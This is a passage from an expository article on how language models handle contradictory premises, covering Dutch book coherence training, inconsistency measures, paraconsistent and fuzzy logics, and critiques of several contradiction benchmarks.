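Since the Dutch book measure doesn't require correct answers, it could also be used to train a model, by penalizing the model whenever a trader can profit from it. Andrews proposes this as a supplement to other kinds of training, and warns that a model could satisfy every requirement of rationality and still have terrible beliefs and goals. Dragonevskiy has tried this kind of training on small models.

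He first measured how incoherent four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters were before this training. Within one question format, the typical profit was close to zero for Qwen2.5 models with at least three billion parameters. But the models often gave the same statement different credences in different formats, such as a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question. A trader who bought in one format and sold in the other made an average of 0.15 per unit staked against the smallest model and 0.06 against the largest.

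Dragonevskiy suggests that this inconsistency comes from learning to predict text. Suppose half the authors in the training data assert a claim and half deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A model that predicts text perfectly might learn to give the claim a probability of 0.7 in one style and 0.3 in the other. Its credences are coherent within each style, but a trader could profit by buying bets on the claim at 0.3 and selling them at 0.7. More data won't remove the difference, because the model needs it to predict text well. Style is useful evidence about what text comes next, but the fact that a user asks in Russian is no evidence about whether the claim is true. The explanation fits the effects of irrelevant remarks that Andrews and Sarkar found, though Dragonevskiy concedes that his own experiments weren't designed to test it.

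The training used Qwen2.5-1.5B. The trader bet on statements and their negations, and on the same statement in two formats. The model lost points for the trader's profit and for wrong answers to factual questions. In the first experiment, the model became almost perfectly coherent on negations, but in two of four runs it did so by sacrificing accuracy, giving either credences of 0.5 for everything or extreme credences that agreed with each other but had little to do with the facts.

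A second experiment added a calibration penalty, which compared the credences with the truth wherever it was known. The table shows averages over ten runs for each kind of training, with profits given per unit staked.

| Training | Profit on negations | Profit across formats | Facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55.3% |
| Facts | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% |
| Facts and calibration penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 | not reported |
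| Facts, calibration penalty and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% |

Ordinary training on facts made the model slightly less coherent. The calibration penalty alone improved the credences on negations but not across formats, so the improvement across formats came from the trader. The full method also worked on Phi-3.5, a model from another family. One of four runs with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed, although small adjustments seemed to prevent this.

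These experiments gave the trader the relationships between statements, which often aren't available in ordinary text. Dragonevskiy therefore also trained a small network to choose the bets. It chose among four real opportunities and four false ones, such as a statement paired with the negation of something unrelated, without labels showing which were real. By the end it put about 75% of its stakes on the real ones, up from about half at the start, and the model trained against it became about as coherent as in the earlier experiments.

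Most worryingly, Dragonevskiy found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model looked almost perfectly coherent before any of this training, with a typical profit of 0.0001 within one format, even though it gave nearly all statements a credence close to 0 or 1. It gave such extreme credences even to statements about invented people and objects, where 0.5 would usually have been appropriate. Confident answers pass most checks as long as they agree with each other, as the dogmatic forecaster's do.

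But the model's answers didn't always agree. On comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths, the typical profit on negations and paraphrases was between 0.43 and 0.48, out of a maximum of 0.5. On a negation, a profit of 0.5 means the model was certain that a statement and its opposite were both true, or certain that both were false. The average over all topics hid this inconsistency because the model was nearly perfect on easier subjects such as capital cities.

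Questions about invented things can help distinguish overconfidence from good judgment. SmolLM3-3B, the only model outside the Qwen family in that comparison, was much more confident about real things than about invented ones, as one would expect of a model whose credences reflect what it has learned. A coherence score alone would not have shown this difference.

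## Would these tests detect premises from which everything follows?

The four statements in the refund example contradict one another, so in classical logic they entail every statement, including that Ana's order shipped from Lisbon. A good test would show the tester this contradiction and would not approve the claim about Lisbon. Few of the methods described so far do both.

### Solvers

A tester that checks only entailment gives the solver the four premises plus "the order did not ship from Lisbon". The solver finds a contradiction, so the tester approves the claim that the order shipped from Lisbon. The opposite claim passes too, because the four premises already contradict each other. The tester can prevent this by first running the solver on the premises alone and stopping if it finds a contradiction.

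If testers stop the solver after a minute and it hasn't found a contradiction, the premises may still contain one.

Many solvers also list the statements that produced a contradiction, which is a partial safeguard. For the Lisbon claim, a list of only the statements needed for the contradiction would contain the four premises but not the denied conclusion, so a reader could see that the conclusion played no part. But for "Ana gets no refund", the solver might list Rule 1, Fact 2 and the denied conclusion, which looks like an ordinary proof even though the premises also prove the opposite.

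### Judges and related questions

A judge that compares the premises two or three at a time finds no contradiction. It has to check all four together, as in the repair method of He and colleagues, and correctly conclude that they are inconsistent.

ARES, which scores each step of an argument, takes the premises as given and would produce odd scores here. It keeps each premise with probability 0.95, so all four are present in about 81% of runs (0.95⁴). If its judge applied classical entailment perfectly, everything would follow in those runs, and nothing about shipping would follow in the rest. "The order shipped from Lisbon" and its negation would therefore both score about 0.81. A judge with a looser, more everyday standard for what follows would probably do better.

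Asking whether a claim follows and whether its negation follows can expose a contradiction in the premises, but only if the tester asks about the disputed claim. A model that applies each rule in turn may answer yes to both "does it follow that Ana gets a refund?" and "does it follow that she gets none?". If the tester instead asks about an unrelated claim, such as one about Lisbon, and the model answers no to both questions, the answers don't reveal the contradiction.

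Asking both whether Ana gets a refund and whether she does not can still fail to reveal that the premises contradict each other. A model that treats Rule 2 as an exception to Rule 1 without saying so will answer yes to the first question and no to the second, so its answers will be consistent. If the model answers yes to both, the tester may blame the model when the premises are at fault.

### Credences

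Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.95 to each rule and 0.90 to each fact. The four credences add up to 3.70, but at most three of the four statements can be true. A trader sells the model a ticket on each statement that pays $1 if the statement is true. The trader collects $3.70 and pays out at most $3, which guarantees a profit of 70 cents on four tickets, or 0.175 per unit staked. No other set of bets guarantees more per unit staked, because lowering all four credences by 0.175 would make them coherent.

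This works only if the tester includes all four statements. Any three of the credences are coherent, because any three of the statements are consistent. The tester also needs a list of the situations that the statements distinguish, and anyone who has that list can already see that no situation makes all four true.

The profit measures overconfidence, not contradiction itself. A model that gave each statement a credence of 0.75 would reasonably pass, since each statement can be probably true even when at least one must be false. When a contradiction depends on more statements, a model can coherently give each one a higher credence. In the earlier example with ten people and nine shifts, the contradiction requires all 45 claims, so a model could coherently give each a credence of 44/45, or about 0.978.

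The calculation changes if the model has to take the premises as certain. The probability of a conclusion C given premises Δ is

P(C | Δ) = P(C and Δ) / P(Δ).

Contradictory premises have probability 0, so the formula for conditional probability divides 0 by 0. *A Simple Generative Model of Logical Reasoning and Statistical Learning* (Kido, 2023) covers this case in a theorem on probability and entailment. Under this theorem, if the premises are consistent and every situation has nonzero probability, a conclusion has conditional probability 1 exactly when the premises entail it, but if the premises are contradictory, the conditional probability is undefined.

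Bets can't determine what probability the model should give the Lisbon claim. When two people bet on the claim on condition that the premises are true, they call off the bet if any premise is false, and at least one of these premises always is. The model could therefore state any probability without risking a loss. By contrast, Wu and colleagues' formula for entailment gives the claim a 1.

### Two kinds of entailment in fuzzy logic

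Fuzzy logicians define entailment in two ways. Under the truth-preserving definition, which was given earlier, a conclusion follows if it has degree 1 whenever all the premises do, so contradictory premises still entail everything. Under the degree-preserving definition, a conclusion follows if it is always at least as true as the least true premise, so contradictory premises need not entail everything.

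Coniglio, Esteva and Godo (2013), in *Logics of formal inconsistency arising from systems of fuzzy logic*, show when the degree-preserving definition avoids explosion. It does so exactly when the logic does not prove ¬(A ∧ ¬A), where ∧ takes the smaller of two degrees. Under the Łukasiewicz rules, A and "not A" can both have degree 0.5, so this formula isn't always fully true and contradictions need not explode. Gödel and product logic normally use a stricter "not", under which one side of a contradiction always has degree 0, so everything still follows. (With 1 − x as "not", as in the table of fuzzy rules given earlier, both sides could have degree 0.5 and the explosion would stop.)

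The refund example illustrates the Łukasiewicz version. Let "Ana is a member" and "Ana bought more than 30 days ago" each have degree 0.75, and let "Ana gets a refund" have degree 0.5. Each rule then has degree 1 − 0.75 + 0.5 = 0.75. All four premises hold to degree 0.75, but "the order shipped from Lisbon" can have degree 0, so it doesn't follow from them.

With the same numbers, this definition also rules out an ordinary conclusion. Rule 2 and Fact 1 both have degree 0.75, but "Ana gets a refund" has only 0.5, so it doesn't follow from them, even if the other two statements are left out. A degree-preserving logic allows the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B" only when "if A then B" is a theorem of the logic, and a shop's refund policy never is. A tester who switched to this definition would reject the Lisbon claim, but also most ordinary conclusions.

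Coniglio and colleagues mainly propose an operator that marks a statement as behaving classically. A statement and its negation together entail everything if the statement is marked, but need not otherwise. In Łukasiewicz logic with truth degrees from 0 to 1, only one such operator meets their conditions. It gives 1 to statements with degree 0 or 1, and 0 to all others. A tester could mark "Ana gets a refund", which is either true or false, and leave "the shoes are worn" unmarked. This would separate real contradictions from borderline cases, though someone would still have to decide which statements are vague.

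The table shows how each test handles the four refund statements.

| Test | Does it reveal the contradiction? | Result for "the order shipped from Lisbon" |
|---|---|---|
| Solver, entailment only | No | Approved |
| Solver, premises checked first | Yes | Not tested, because the check stops |
| Judge comparing pairs | No | Not tested |
| ARES with a perfect classical judge | No | 0.81 |
| Claim and negation, about the refund | Only if the model accepts both | Not tested |
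| Claim and negation, about Lisbon | Not if the model denies both | Not approved if the model denies both |
| Dutch book over all four credences | Yes, if they add up to more than 3 | Not tested |
| Conditional probability | Yes, by division by zero | Undefined |
| Wu and colleagues' formula | No | 1 |
| Fuzzy logic, truth-preserving | No | Follows |
| Łukasiewicz logic, degree-preserving | No | Doesn't follow |
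| Gödel or product logic, degree-preserving | No | Follows |

### Counting the contradictions

A tester who finds contradictory premises may want to know how bad the problem is. An inconsistency measure gives a premise set a number, which is 0 if the set is consistent and larger for more severe inconsistency. Weinzierl and Corea (2025), in *(Neural-Symbolic) Machine Learning for Inconsistency Measurement*, study two of the many that researchers have proposed:

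- the number of minimal inconsistent sets
- the number of different basic statements that occur in those sets

In one of their examples, the premises are a, ¬a, a → b and ¬b ∧ c. There are two minimal inconsistent sets, {a, ¬a} and {a, a → b, ¬b ∧ c}, so the first measure is 2. The second is 3 because a, b and c all occur in those sets, although c contributes to neither contradiction. For the refund example, the first measure is 1 and the second is 3. The three basic statements are that Ana is a member, that she bought more than 30 days ago and that she gets a refund.

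These counts can be misleading. The 45 claims about work shifts form a single minimal inconsistent set, so they get the same count as "a" and "not a". If the shop has ten members who each bought more than 30 days ago, the count rises to ten, although a one-sentence exception to Rule 1 would remove all ten contradictions.

Both measures are also hard to compute and, as far as anyone knows, harder than deciding whether the premises are consistent. In Weinzierl and Corea's artificial data, a set of at most 15 formulas built from three basic statements had as many as 51 minimal inconsistent sets. So they trained regression models and small neural networks to predict the numbers, and report useful approximations in many settings. An approximation may be good enough for ranking thousands of loan applications by how contradictory they are, but it is poorly suited to detecting explosion. Everything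 follows from a single contradiction, so a tester needs to know whether the number is exactly 0.

Minimal inconsistent sets can also hide a conflict. Salhi (2024), in *A Variable Occurrence-Centric Framework for Inconsistency Handling (Extended Version)*, discusses the premises p ∧ q, ¬p ∧ r and ¬q ∨ ¬r. For example:

- Ana is a member and paid by card.
- Ana is not a member and bought sale shoes.
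- Ana did not both pay by card and buy sale shoes.

The only minimal inconsistent set contains the first two statements, which contradict each other about membership. Correcting one of them resolves that contradiction but not the conflict about the card and the sale shoes.

Salhi finds such conflicts by letting each occurrence of a basic statement have a different meaning, then identifying which occurrences must have the same meaning for a contradiction to arise. This method also suggests repairs that don't delete anything. In his example, two medical laboratories disagree about whether a patient has a high temperature because one counts 39°C as high and the other starts at 40°C.

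In the refund example, each of the three basic statements occurs twice, and the contradiction disappears if the two occurrences of any one statement mean different things. The rule might count days from delivery while the fact counts them from purchase. "Refund" might mean cash in Rule 1 and store credit in Rule 2. Or Ana might belong to a free mailing list while Rule 2 covers only paying members. For a real returns policy, asking about these possibilities is probably more useful than deciding which sentence to delete.

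### Reasoning from the consistent parts

If the premises can't be repaired, a tester can still ask what their consistent parts support. A maximal consistent subset is a consistent set of premises that would become contradictory if any of the remaining premises were added. The refund example has four such subsets, each leaving out one statement. Salhi reports that Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed accepting a conclusion only if every maximal consistent subset entails it.

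Two of the four subsets entail that Ana gets a refund and two entail that she doesn't, so neither conclusion passes. The Lisbon claim doesn't pass either, because no subset entails it. Even "Ana is a member" fails, since one subset entails the opposite. But if the shop adds a consistent set of rules about deliveries, every maximal subset includes them, and the tester can check conclusions about deliveries as usual.

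The number of subsets can grow quickly. With ten customers like Ana, there are 1,026: one without Rule 1, one without Rule 2, and 1,024 that keep both rules and drop one of the two facts about each customer.

Kido avoids the division by zero with a similar idea. He gives every statement a small chance of being misread and lets that chance shrink towards zero. In the limit, the only situations that count are those in which the most premises are true. If every situation has nonzero probability, a conclusion gets probability 1 exactly when all the largest consistent subsets of the premises entail it.

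Ana's case has four such situations, and a different premise is false in each. If they are equally likely, the probability of a refund is 0.5 and the probability that she is a member is 0.75. The probability of the Lisbon claim does not change if shipping is independent of membership, dates and refunds.

Counting premises sometimes gives sensible results. With two customers like Ana, each of the largest subsets leaves out only one rule, because keeping both rules would mean dropping a fact about each customer. The method therefore keeps the facts that both customers are members and bought more than 30 days ago, and treats only their refunds as disputed. But the result depends on how the policy is written. If the policy repeats Rule 1 in different words, the probability of Ana's refund falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the repetition adds no information.

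### Four truth values

Paraconsistent logic leaves the premises as they are and changes what follows from them. In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap described how a computer might reason from incomplete or inconsistent information. For each statement, it keeps separate records of whether it has been told that the statement is true and whether it has been told that it is false. This gives four values:

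| Told true? | Told false? | Value | Refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True | "The shop closes at six", if a premise says so |
| No | Yes | False | "The shop closes at five", if a premise denies it |
| Yes | Yes | Both | "Ana gets a refund" |
| No | No | Neither | "The order shipped from Lisbon" |

A conclusion follows if, whenever all the premises are told true, it is told true as well, even if any of them are also told false. This definition blocks the last step in deriving explosion, which infers "the order shipped from Lisbon" from "Ana gets a refund, or the order shipped from Lisbon" and "Ana gets no refund". If "Ana gets a refund" has the value "both", both premises are told true, but the conclusion may not be.

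Unfortunately, some good arguments have the same form. If Rule 2 means "either Ana is not a member, or she gets a refund", then Rule 2 and Fact 1 no longer entail that she gets a refund, because "Ana is a member" could have the value "both". A practical system therefore needs a stronger "if" for its rules.

### A language model inside a paraconsistent logic

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neuro-symbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, use a language model to supply the truth values. Systems such as LINC use a model only to translate, but here the logic program consults the model about individual facts as it reasons:

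1. The program turns a basic statement into a prompt, such as "America was discovered in 1492".
2. It asks the model to verify the statement, and the model ends its answer with "verified" or "cannot verify".
3. It separately asks the model to refute the statement, and the model ends with "refuted" or "cannot refute".
4. It repeats both questions several times, takes the majority answers, and stores the pair so that the value can't change during the reasoning.

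The model could neither verify nor refute the statement about America, because the date fits a European account of the discovery but leaves out indigenous peoples and Norse explorers, so the value is "neither". Each half of the pair can also be undefined if the model gives no usable answer, which makes nine possible values, but the model always gave a usable answer in the experiments.

The program uses Angell's logic of analytic containment, which is stricter than Belnap's. In Angell's logic, an "or" statement is undefined if any part of it is undefined, so "Ana gets a refund" doesn't entail "Ana gets a refund, or the order shipped from Lisbon".

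Two theorems establish that the logic remains sound and complete when the program consults a language model. Soundness means that every conclusion the program can prove follows in this logic, and completeness means that it can prove every conclusion that follows. The theorems hold because, whatever the model answers, the stored values are one of the assignments that the logic already allowed, and every allowed assignment could in principle be a set of stored answers. The same conclusions are therefore valid with or without the model.

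The theorems would hold even if the model answered at random. The extended journal version (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) states that they don't concern the quality of the model's answers. Readers who see "sound and complete" in the title could easily expect the theorems to guarantee more.

Allen and colleagues measured that quality using 400 question-and-answer pairs from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA. Half of the answers were correct. Six models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the answers, responding either to one true-or-false question or to separate requests to verify and refute them. With the second method, only results of "true" or "false" counted as verdicts.

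| Questions | Models | F1, one question | F1, two questions | Share with a verdict, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Larger | 0.633 | 0.699 | 58.9% |
| GPQA | Smaller | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50.4% |
| SimpleQA | Larger | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58.4% |
| SimpleQA | Smaller | 0.570 | 0.624 | 49.9% |

On average, asking both ways raised F1 by 0.062 but left 45.6% of the answers without a verdict and took about twice as much computation. The comparison favours the two-question method because its F1 covers only the cases it didn't skip, while the single question's F1 covers all of them. Most reasonable ways of skipping hard cases would raise F1. To show that this one is better than others, the researchers would need to compare it with a method that skips equally many cases by another rule, for example skipping those where repeated answers disagree.

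About 30% of the answers got the value "both". Allen and colleagues interpret this as inconsistency in the model's knowledge, but the prompts may have caused some of these results. One version of the verification prompt tells the model that its goal "is not to find fault", while the matching refutation prompt tells it to build a case against the answer. With these prompts, GPT models gave the value "both" to 59.0% of SimpleQA answers and Claude models to 19.6%. The difference may partly reflect how readily each model argues for the side it is asked to argue.

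The journal version adds a working reasoner and an example about medication safety. The researchers entered 28 rules and 200 facts about drugs, including some deliberately false rules, such as that benzodiazepines are not addictive. The program derived 712 further statements and asked GPT-4o to verify and refute each three times, for 4,272 queries. It found 92 conflicts between what the rules implied and GPT-4o's answers. The conflicts involved all 25 opioids that a false rule had classed as non-addictive, and 11 beta-blockers that another had classed as safe for people with asthma. The run took under 13 minutes, nearly all of it waiting for GPT-4o.

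This is a useful way to find false rules, but it is a weak test of paraconsistent logic. A simple program could have listed every derived statement that GPT-4o refuted. The logic matters afterwards, when someone wants to keep reasoning without first fixing the 92 conflicts. Allen and colleagues also stress that the statements remained satisfiable despite the conflicts, but any set of asserted sentences is satisfiable in this logic, because giving every basic statement the value "both" makes every sentence true (as well as false). Allen and colleagues leave a comparison with classical reasoning, and a full analysis of errors, to future work.

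### Asking about something unrelated

Noticing a contradiction is different from inferring everything from it, so a test for one doesn't detect the other. One model might overlook the contradiction about Ana's refund and still refuse to conclude anything about Lisbon, while another might point out the contradiction and conclude, by the textbook rule, that everything follows. Questions about the refund can't distinguish these models, because the premises contain an ordinary argument for each answer. The tester has to ask about a claim that no consistent part of the premises supports.

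In the basic probe, the tester gives a model the four refund statements and asks whether it follows that the order shipped from Lisbon. In a separate conversation, the tester asks whether it follows that the order did not ship from Lisbon. Answering yes to both suggests explosive inference, while a single yes may just mean that the model finds that answer plausible.

The probe needs several controls:

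- The tester asks the same questions after replacing Fact 1 with "Ana is not a member". This makes the premises consistent but barely changes the text, so it shows how often the model says yes for other reasons.
- The tester adds two harmless premises, that parcels over 2 kg go by courier and that Ben's parcel weighs 3 kg, and asks whether Ben's parcel goes by courier. A model that denies this may be answering no to everything, and its no about Lisbon would be a vacuous pass.
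- A solver confirms that every maximal consistent subset leaves the unrelated claim undetermined. Otherwise a yes could be an ordinary inference.
- The tester uses many unrelated claims and shuffles the premises, in case the model has a habit connected with one city or one order.
- In another separate conversation, the tester asks whether all the premises can be true together. Asking this first in the same conversation would hint at the problem.

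The table shows the correct answers to "does it follow?", with the two premises about parcels included throughout.

| Claim | Consistent premises | Contradictory premises, classical logic | Contradictory premises, without explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order shipped from Lisbon | No | Yes | No |
| The order did not ship from Lisbon | No | Yes | No |
| Ben's parcel goes by courier | Yes | Yes | Yes |

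As the table shows, yes is the correct answer about Lisbon in classical logic. The prompt must therefore specify the kind of reasoning the tester wants. Two yeses show that the model has applied the definition correctly if the test is of classical logic, but they are mistakes if the question is what a shop assistant could reasonably conclude.

A tester can also ask for credences instead of yes-or-no answers. The unpublished paper *Bayes Meets Entailment and Prediction* (Kido and Okamoto, 2020) provides a possible baseline. It uses the same shrinking chance of misreading as Kido's later work, and shows that a claim keeps its original probability when the only premise is a plain contradiction. By that baseline, a model that gives the Lisbon claim 0.1 without any premises should still give the claim about 0.1, and its negation about 0.9, after reading the four refund statements. Explosive inference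 would push both numbers towards 1.

The consistent version of the premises is still necessary here, because mentioning a shop and a customer could itself change the model's guess about where the order came from. A suitable score is the sum of the model's credences in the claim and its negation under the contradictory premises, minus that sum under the consistent premises. A change in the guess alone leaves the score at 0, as long as the two credences still add up to 1. Full explosion, where the model gives both the claim and its negation a credence of 1, raises the score to 1.

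## What do models conclude from premises that contradict each other?

Several experiments give models contradictory premises and record their answers. Nearly all of them ask about a conclusion that some of the premises support, which is like asking about Ana's refund rather than about Lisbon. The results also depend heavily on which answer each experiment was designed to count as correct.

### A contradiction among the facts

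*Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) generates all its problems from one template, in which Anne is green or blue. Anyone green or blue is cold, anyone cold is rough, anyone rough is young, and anyone young is cold and nice. The model has to say whether each of four statements is true or false, namely that Anne is cold, that she is rough, that she is young and that she is nice, and all four follow from the premises.

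They then changed the template in four ways:

- They removed a redundant rule, which leaves the answers the same.
- They removed an essential rule, so that some of the conclusions no longer follow and the correct answer to those becomes "false".
- They added the fact that Anne is not cold or not nice, which contradicts the rest.
- They rewrote the rules in equivalent forms, such as contrapositives, sometimes applying two to five such changes at once.

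The table shows how often three small models gave the answer that the paper counts as correct.

| Model | Original | Redundant rule removed | Essential rule removed | Contradiction added | Several rewrites at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 100% | 100% | 29.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 100% | 100% | 25.0% | 0% | 64.5% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 100% | 100% | 25.0% | 0% | 99.3% |

Bao and colleagues call this collapse "logic inertia", meaning that the models keep making familiar deductions when the premises no longer support them. But a program that answered "true" to every question would get almost the same scores. It would get 100% on the original problems and on every equivalent version, and 0% on the contradictory ones. With an essential rule missing, it would get 25% if only one of the four conclusions still followed, as happens when the missing rule is the one from cold to rough.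 Only Qwen2's 64.5% is clearly different. The models may therefore not have been doing any deduction, even on the original problems.

The 0% also depends on the answer key, which marks all four statements "false" once the contradiction is added. In classical logic, all four statements follow from the contradictory premises, and so do their denials. The key makes more sense if "false" means "not established", as it does when a rule is missing. Rescher and Manor's rule, which accepts only what every maximal consistent subset of the premises entails, accepts none of the four statements.

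As a remedy, the paper proposes training a model to check premises before using them. The first stage uses 11,200 training problems, each with an answer that starts by verifying the facts. The second stage uses pairs of answers to train the model to prefer an answer that stops at a contradiction or missing premise over one that carries on.

| Training | Original | Essential rule removed | Contradiction added |
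|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 51.2% | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 50.0% | 39.0% | 86.5% |
| Verification step | 98.8% | 75.3% | 70.5% |
| Verification step and preference pairs | 100% | 73.5% | 100% |

A model could nearly match the high scores in the last row without finding any contradictions. If it answered "true" to everything when the rules looked intact and "false" to everything when it recognized one of the two harmful changes, it would score 100%, 75% and 100%. This shortcut would be easy to learn because the training and test problems come from the same template. It is unclear why the baseline scores only 51.2% on the original problems, when all three models scored 100% on them in the first experiment.

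Bao and colleagues also tested a model with half a billion parameters on two existing datasets. With their method, it scored 98.2% on LogicNLI and 89.4% on the contradictions in MNLI, compared with 58.5% and 34.1% with ordinary training. The MNLI figure covers only contradictory pairs, so a model that always reported a contradiction would score 100%. The contradictions in MNLI are also between a premise and a proposed conclusion, rather than between premises.

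The paper adds that five much stronger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, all failed one question about Anne, but the answer key for that question is doubtful. According to the paper's explanation, Anne is cold and rough, she isn't nice, and whether she is young is undetermined because no rule leads from rough to young. But without that rule, the premises are consistent and entail that she is not young, since anyone young is nice. With the rule, the premises contradict each other, and the paper's key elsewhere gives "false" four times. Some of the five models pointed out an inconsistency and were still marked wrong.

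### A contradiction partway along a chain

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested 16 open-weight models on chains of rules about meaningless symbols. Each chain states that X₀ is true, that if X₀ is true then X₁ is true, that if X₁ is true then X₂ is true, and so on, and the model has to say whether the last symbol is true. Length alone caused few errors. All seven instruction-tuned models, which answer without a long reasoning phase, got every 128-step chain right.

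In the inconsistent version, the chain has five steps and one extra premise says that X₂ is false. To find the conflict, a model has to work out that the first two rules make X₂ true. Comparing the extra premise with the question isn't enough, because the question is still about X₅. The prompt also includes irrelevant rules, such as "if Y₀ then Y₁". The model can answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate", and the benchmark counts "Indeterminate" as correct.

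The seven instruction-tuned models gave that answer once in 840 attempts, and usually answered "True" instead. Most of the reasoning models did much better, but none came close to Islam and colleagues' 95% standard for reliability. The table shows the six reasoning models for which the paper reports separate results for contradictions placed before and after the chain. Each figure comes from 20 prompts.

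| Reasoning model | Contradiction first | Contradiction last |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 75% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55% | 90% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 60% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 5% |

The order of the premises can't change what logically follows from them, but four of these models gave the expected answer much more often when the contradiction came last. Two larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, did better when it came first, so models don't all overlook contradictions in the same position. All 16 models are small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the results may not hold for frontier models.

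A bigger problem with the score is that the prompt, as Islam and colleagues acknowledge, never tells the model to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. In classical logic, the premises entail both X₅ and its denial, so "True" and "False" are equally defensible, and "Indeterminate" is wrong if it means that neither X₅ nor its denial follows.

X₀, the first two rules, and the denial of X₂ can't all be true. Dropping any one of these four premises restores consistency, but X₅ follows only if the denial of X₂ is dropped. Someone who doesn't know which premise is wrong therefore still has good reason not to commit to X₅. A model that answers "True" gets the same score whether it missed the contradiction, detected it and treated the denial of X₂ as a mistake, or applied classical logic.

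The benchmark also lacks a control that would help separate these explanations. "True" is the correct answer to every question without a contradiction, so a model that hardly ever answers "Indeterminate" would get perfect scores on those questions and zero on the contradictory ones. Removing one link from a consistent chain would show whether the instruction-tuned models ever use the label when they should. The instruction-tuned models had only 128 tokens for their answers, while the reasoning models had at least 6,144, so the comparison doesn't show whether the difference comes from their training or from having more tokens to work through the chain.

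### Contradictions where there are none

A model can also report a contradiction that doesn't exist. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, tested this with statements that refer to each other in a circle. For example, A says that B is true, B says that C is false, and C says that A is false and B is true. These statements are consistent if A and B are true and C is false, and none of the other seven combinations of true and false works. Following the references from one statement to the next can't establish whether any of them is true, because A depends on B, B depends on C, and C depends on A and B.

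Unlike the previous benchmark, this one told the models exactly when to use each label. "Inconsistent" meant that no combination satisfied all the conditions. Bae compared 56 circular systems that had a single solution with three kinds of control:

- Grounded twins have the same solution, but the word TRUE or FALSE replaces each reference that closes a circle, so a model can work out the answer step by step.
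- Likelihood-matched controls are grounded versions with wording that the model finds about as predictable as the circular text, in case unfamiliar text causes the errors.
- Constraint twins state the same conditions as a list of requirements on bits, with no mention of truth.

On average, the four models answered "inconsistent" 31.0 percentage points more often for circular systems than for their grounded twins, 37.1 points more often than for likelihood-matched controls, and 36.4 points more often than for constraint twins. The table compares the circular systems with their grounded twins.

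| Model | Called inconsistent, circular | Called inconsistent, grounded | Correct, circular | Correct, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.6% | 4.5% | 17.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 55.4% | 43.8% | 16.1% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.8% | 8.0% | 30.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.5% | 0.9% | 64.3% | 98.2% |

The difference for Llama-3.2-11B could be due to chance. When Bae reran 256 of the prompts one at a time instead of in batches, 81 answers changed, but the average gap between circular and grounded systems stayed about the same.

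Difficulty alone doesn't explain these errors, because the models did worse on the constraint twins than on the circular systems (18% right, compared with 32%) but rarely called the twins inconsistent. Bae concludes that when models can't settle the truth value of a circular statement about truth, they treat the circularity as a sign of contradiction. This works for "this sentence is false", which has no consistent truth value, but it fails whenever a circular system has a solution.

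The same study shows that these models detect real contradictions poorly. They called 64% of the unsolvable circular systems inconsistent, but also 43% of the solvable ones. When Bae restated the unsolvable systems as constraints, without the circular wording, the detection rate fell to 16%. On a separate set of ordinary constraint problems, the four models together recognized 3 contradictions out of 32, all by Qwen3-VL-8B.

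Returns policies and contracts often contain clauses that refer to each other, so a model used as a judge could raise false alarms about them. Bae suggests restating such clauses as constraints and giving them to a solver, because restating them for the model lowers its accuracy.

### What happens inside the model

A model's answer may not reflect everything it computes about a contradiction. In the study of incoherent stories described earlier, the models' internal activations distinguished the incoherent events better than their ratings of the whole stories did. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) reports a similar finding in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Lee wrote 85 statements in 17 groups, each with a puzzling statement, three rewordings and a coherent counterpart. In one group, the puzzling statement describes a figure that is both a perfect square and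 a perfect circle, and the coherent counterpart describes a square drawn inside a circle.

The model had to label each statement as coherent, a contradiction, a paradox or underdetermined, and it was right 55.3% of the time. It overused "paradox", choosing it for 58 of the 85 statements, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones and half of the plain contradictions.

Lee then trained simple classifiers on the activations just before the model answered, and tested them on groups they hadn't seen. The best one separated coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 (the average of the accuracies on the two types, so guessing gives 0.5). The model's answers reached 0.67, and classifiers that used only the length or the words of the statements stayed close to 0.5. The activations therefore contain information about coherence that the answers don't fully reflect. The sample is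 small, though. Every coherent statement was also a control written to go with an incoherent one, so the classifiers may partly have picked up some other difference between the two types.

Bae looked in the activations for the truth value of the statement in question. A classifier trained on true and false sums could partly recover this value for grounded twins, but not for circular systems or constraint twins. The models rarely called constraint twins inconsistent, so a missing truth value isn't enough by itself to make a model report a contradiction.

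Neither study shows whether models represent falsehood and impossibility differently. Lee's labels don't separate true statements from false ones, because "coherent" covers any consistent situation, even one that isn't the case, such as Ana having made her purchase 20 days ago. Bae's false sums, such as 35 + 34 = 70, are also impossible. A direct test would need three groups of statements about the same subjects: true ones, false ones that could have been true, and impossible ones.

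### When one rule should override another

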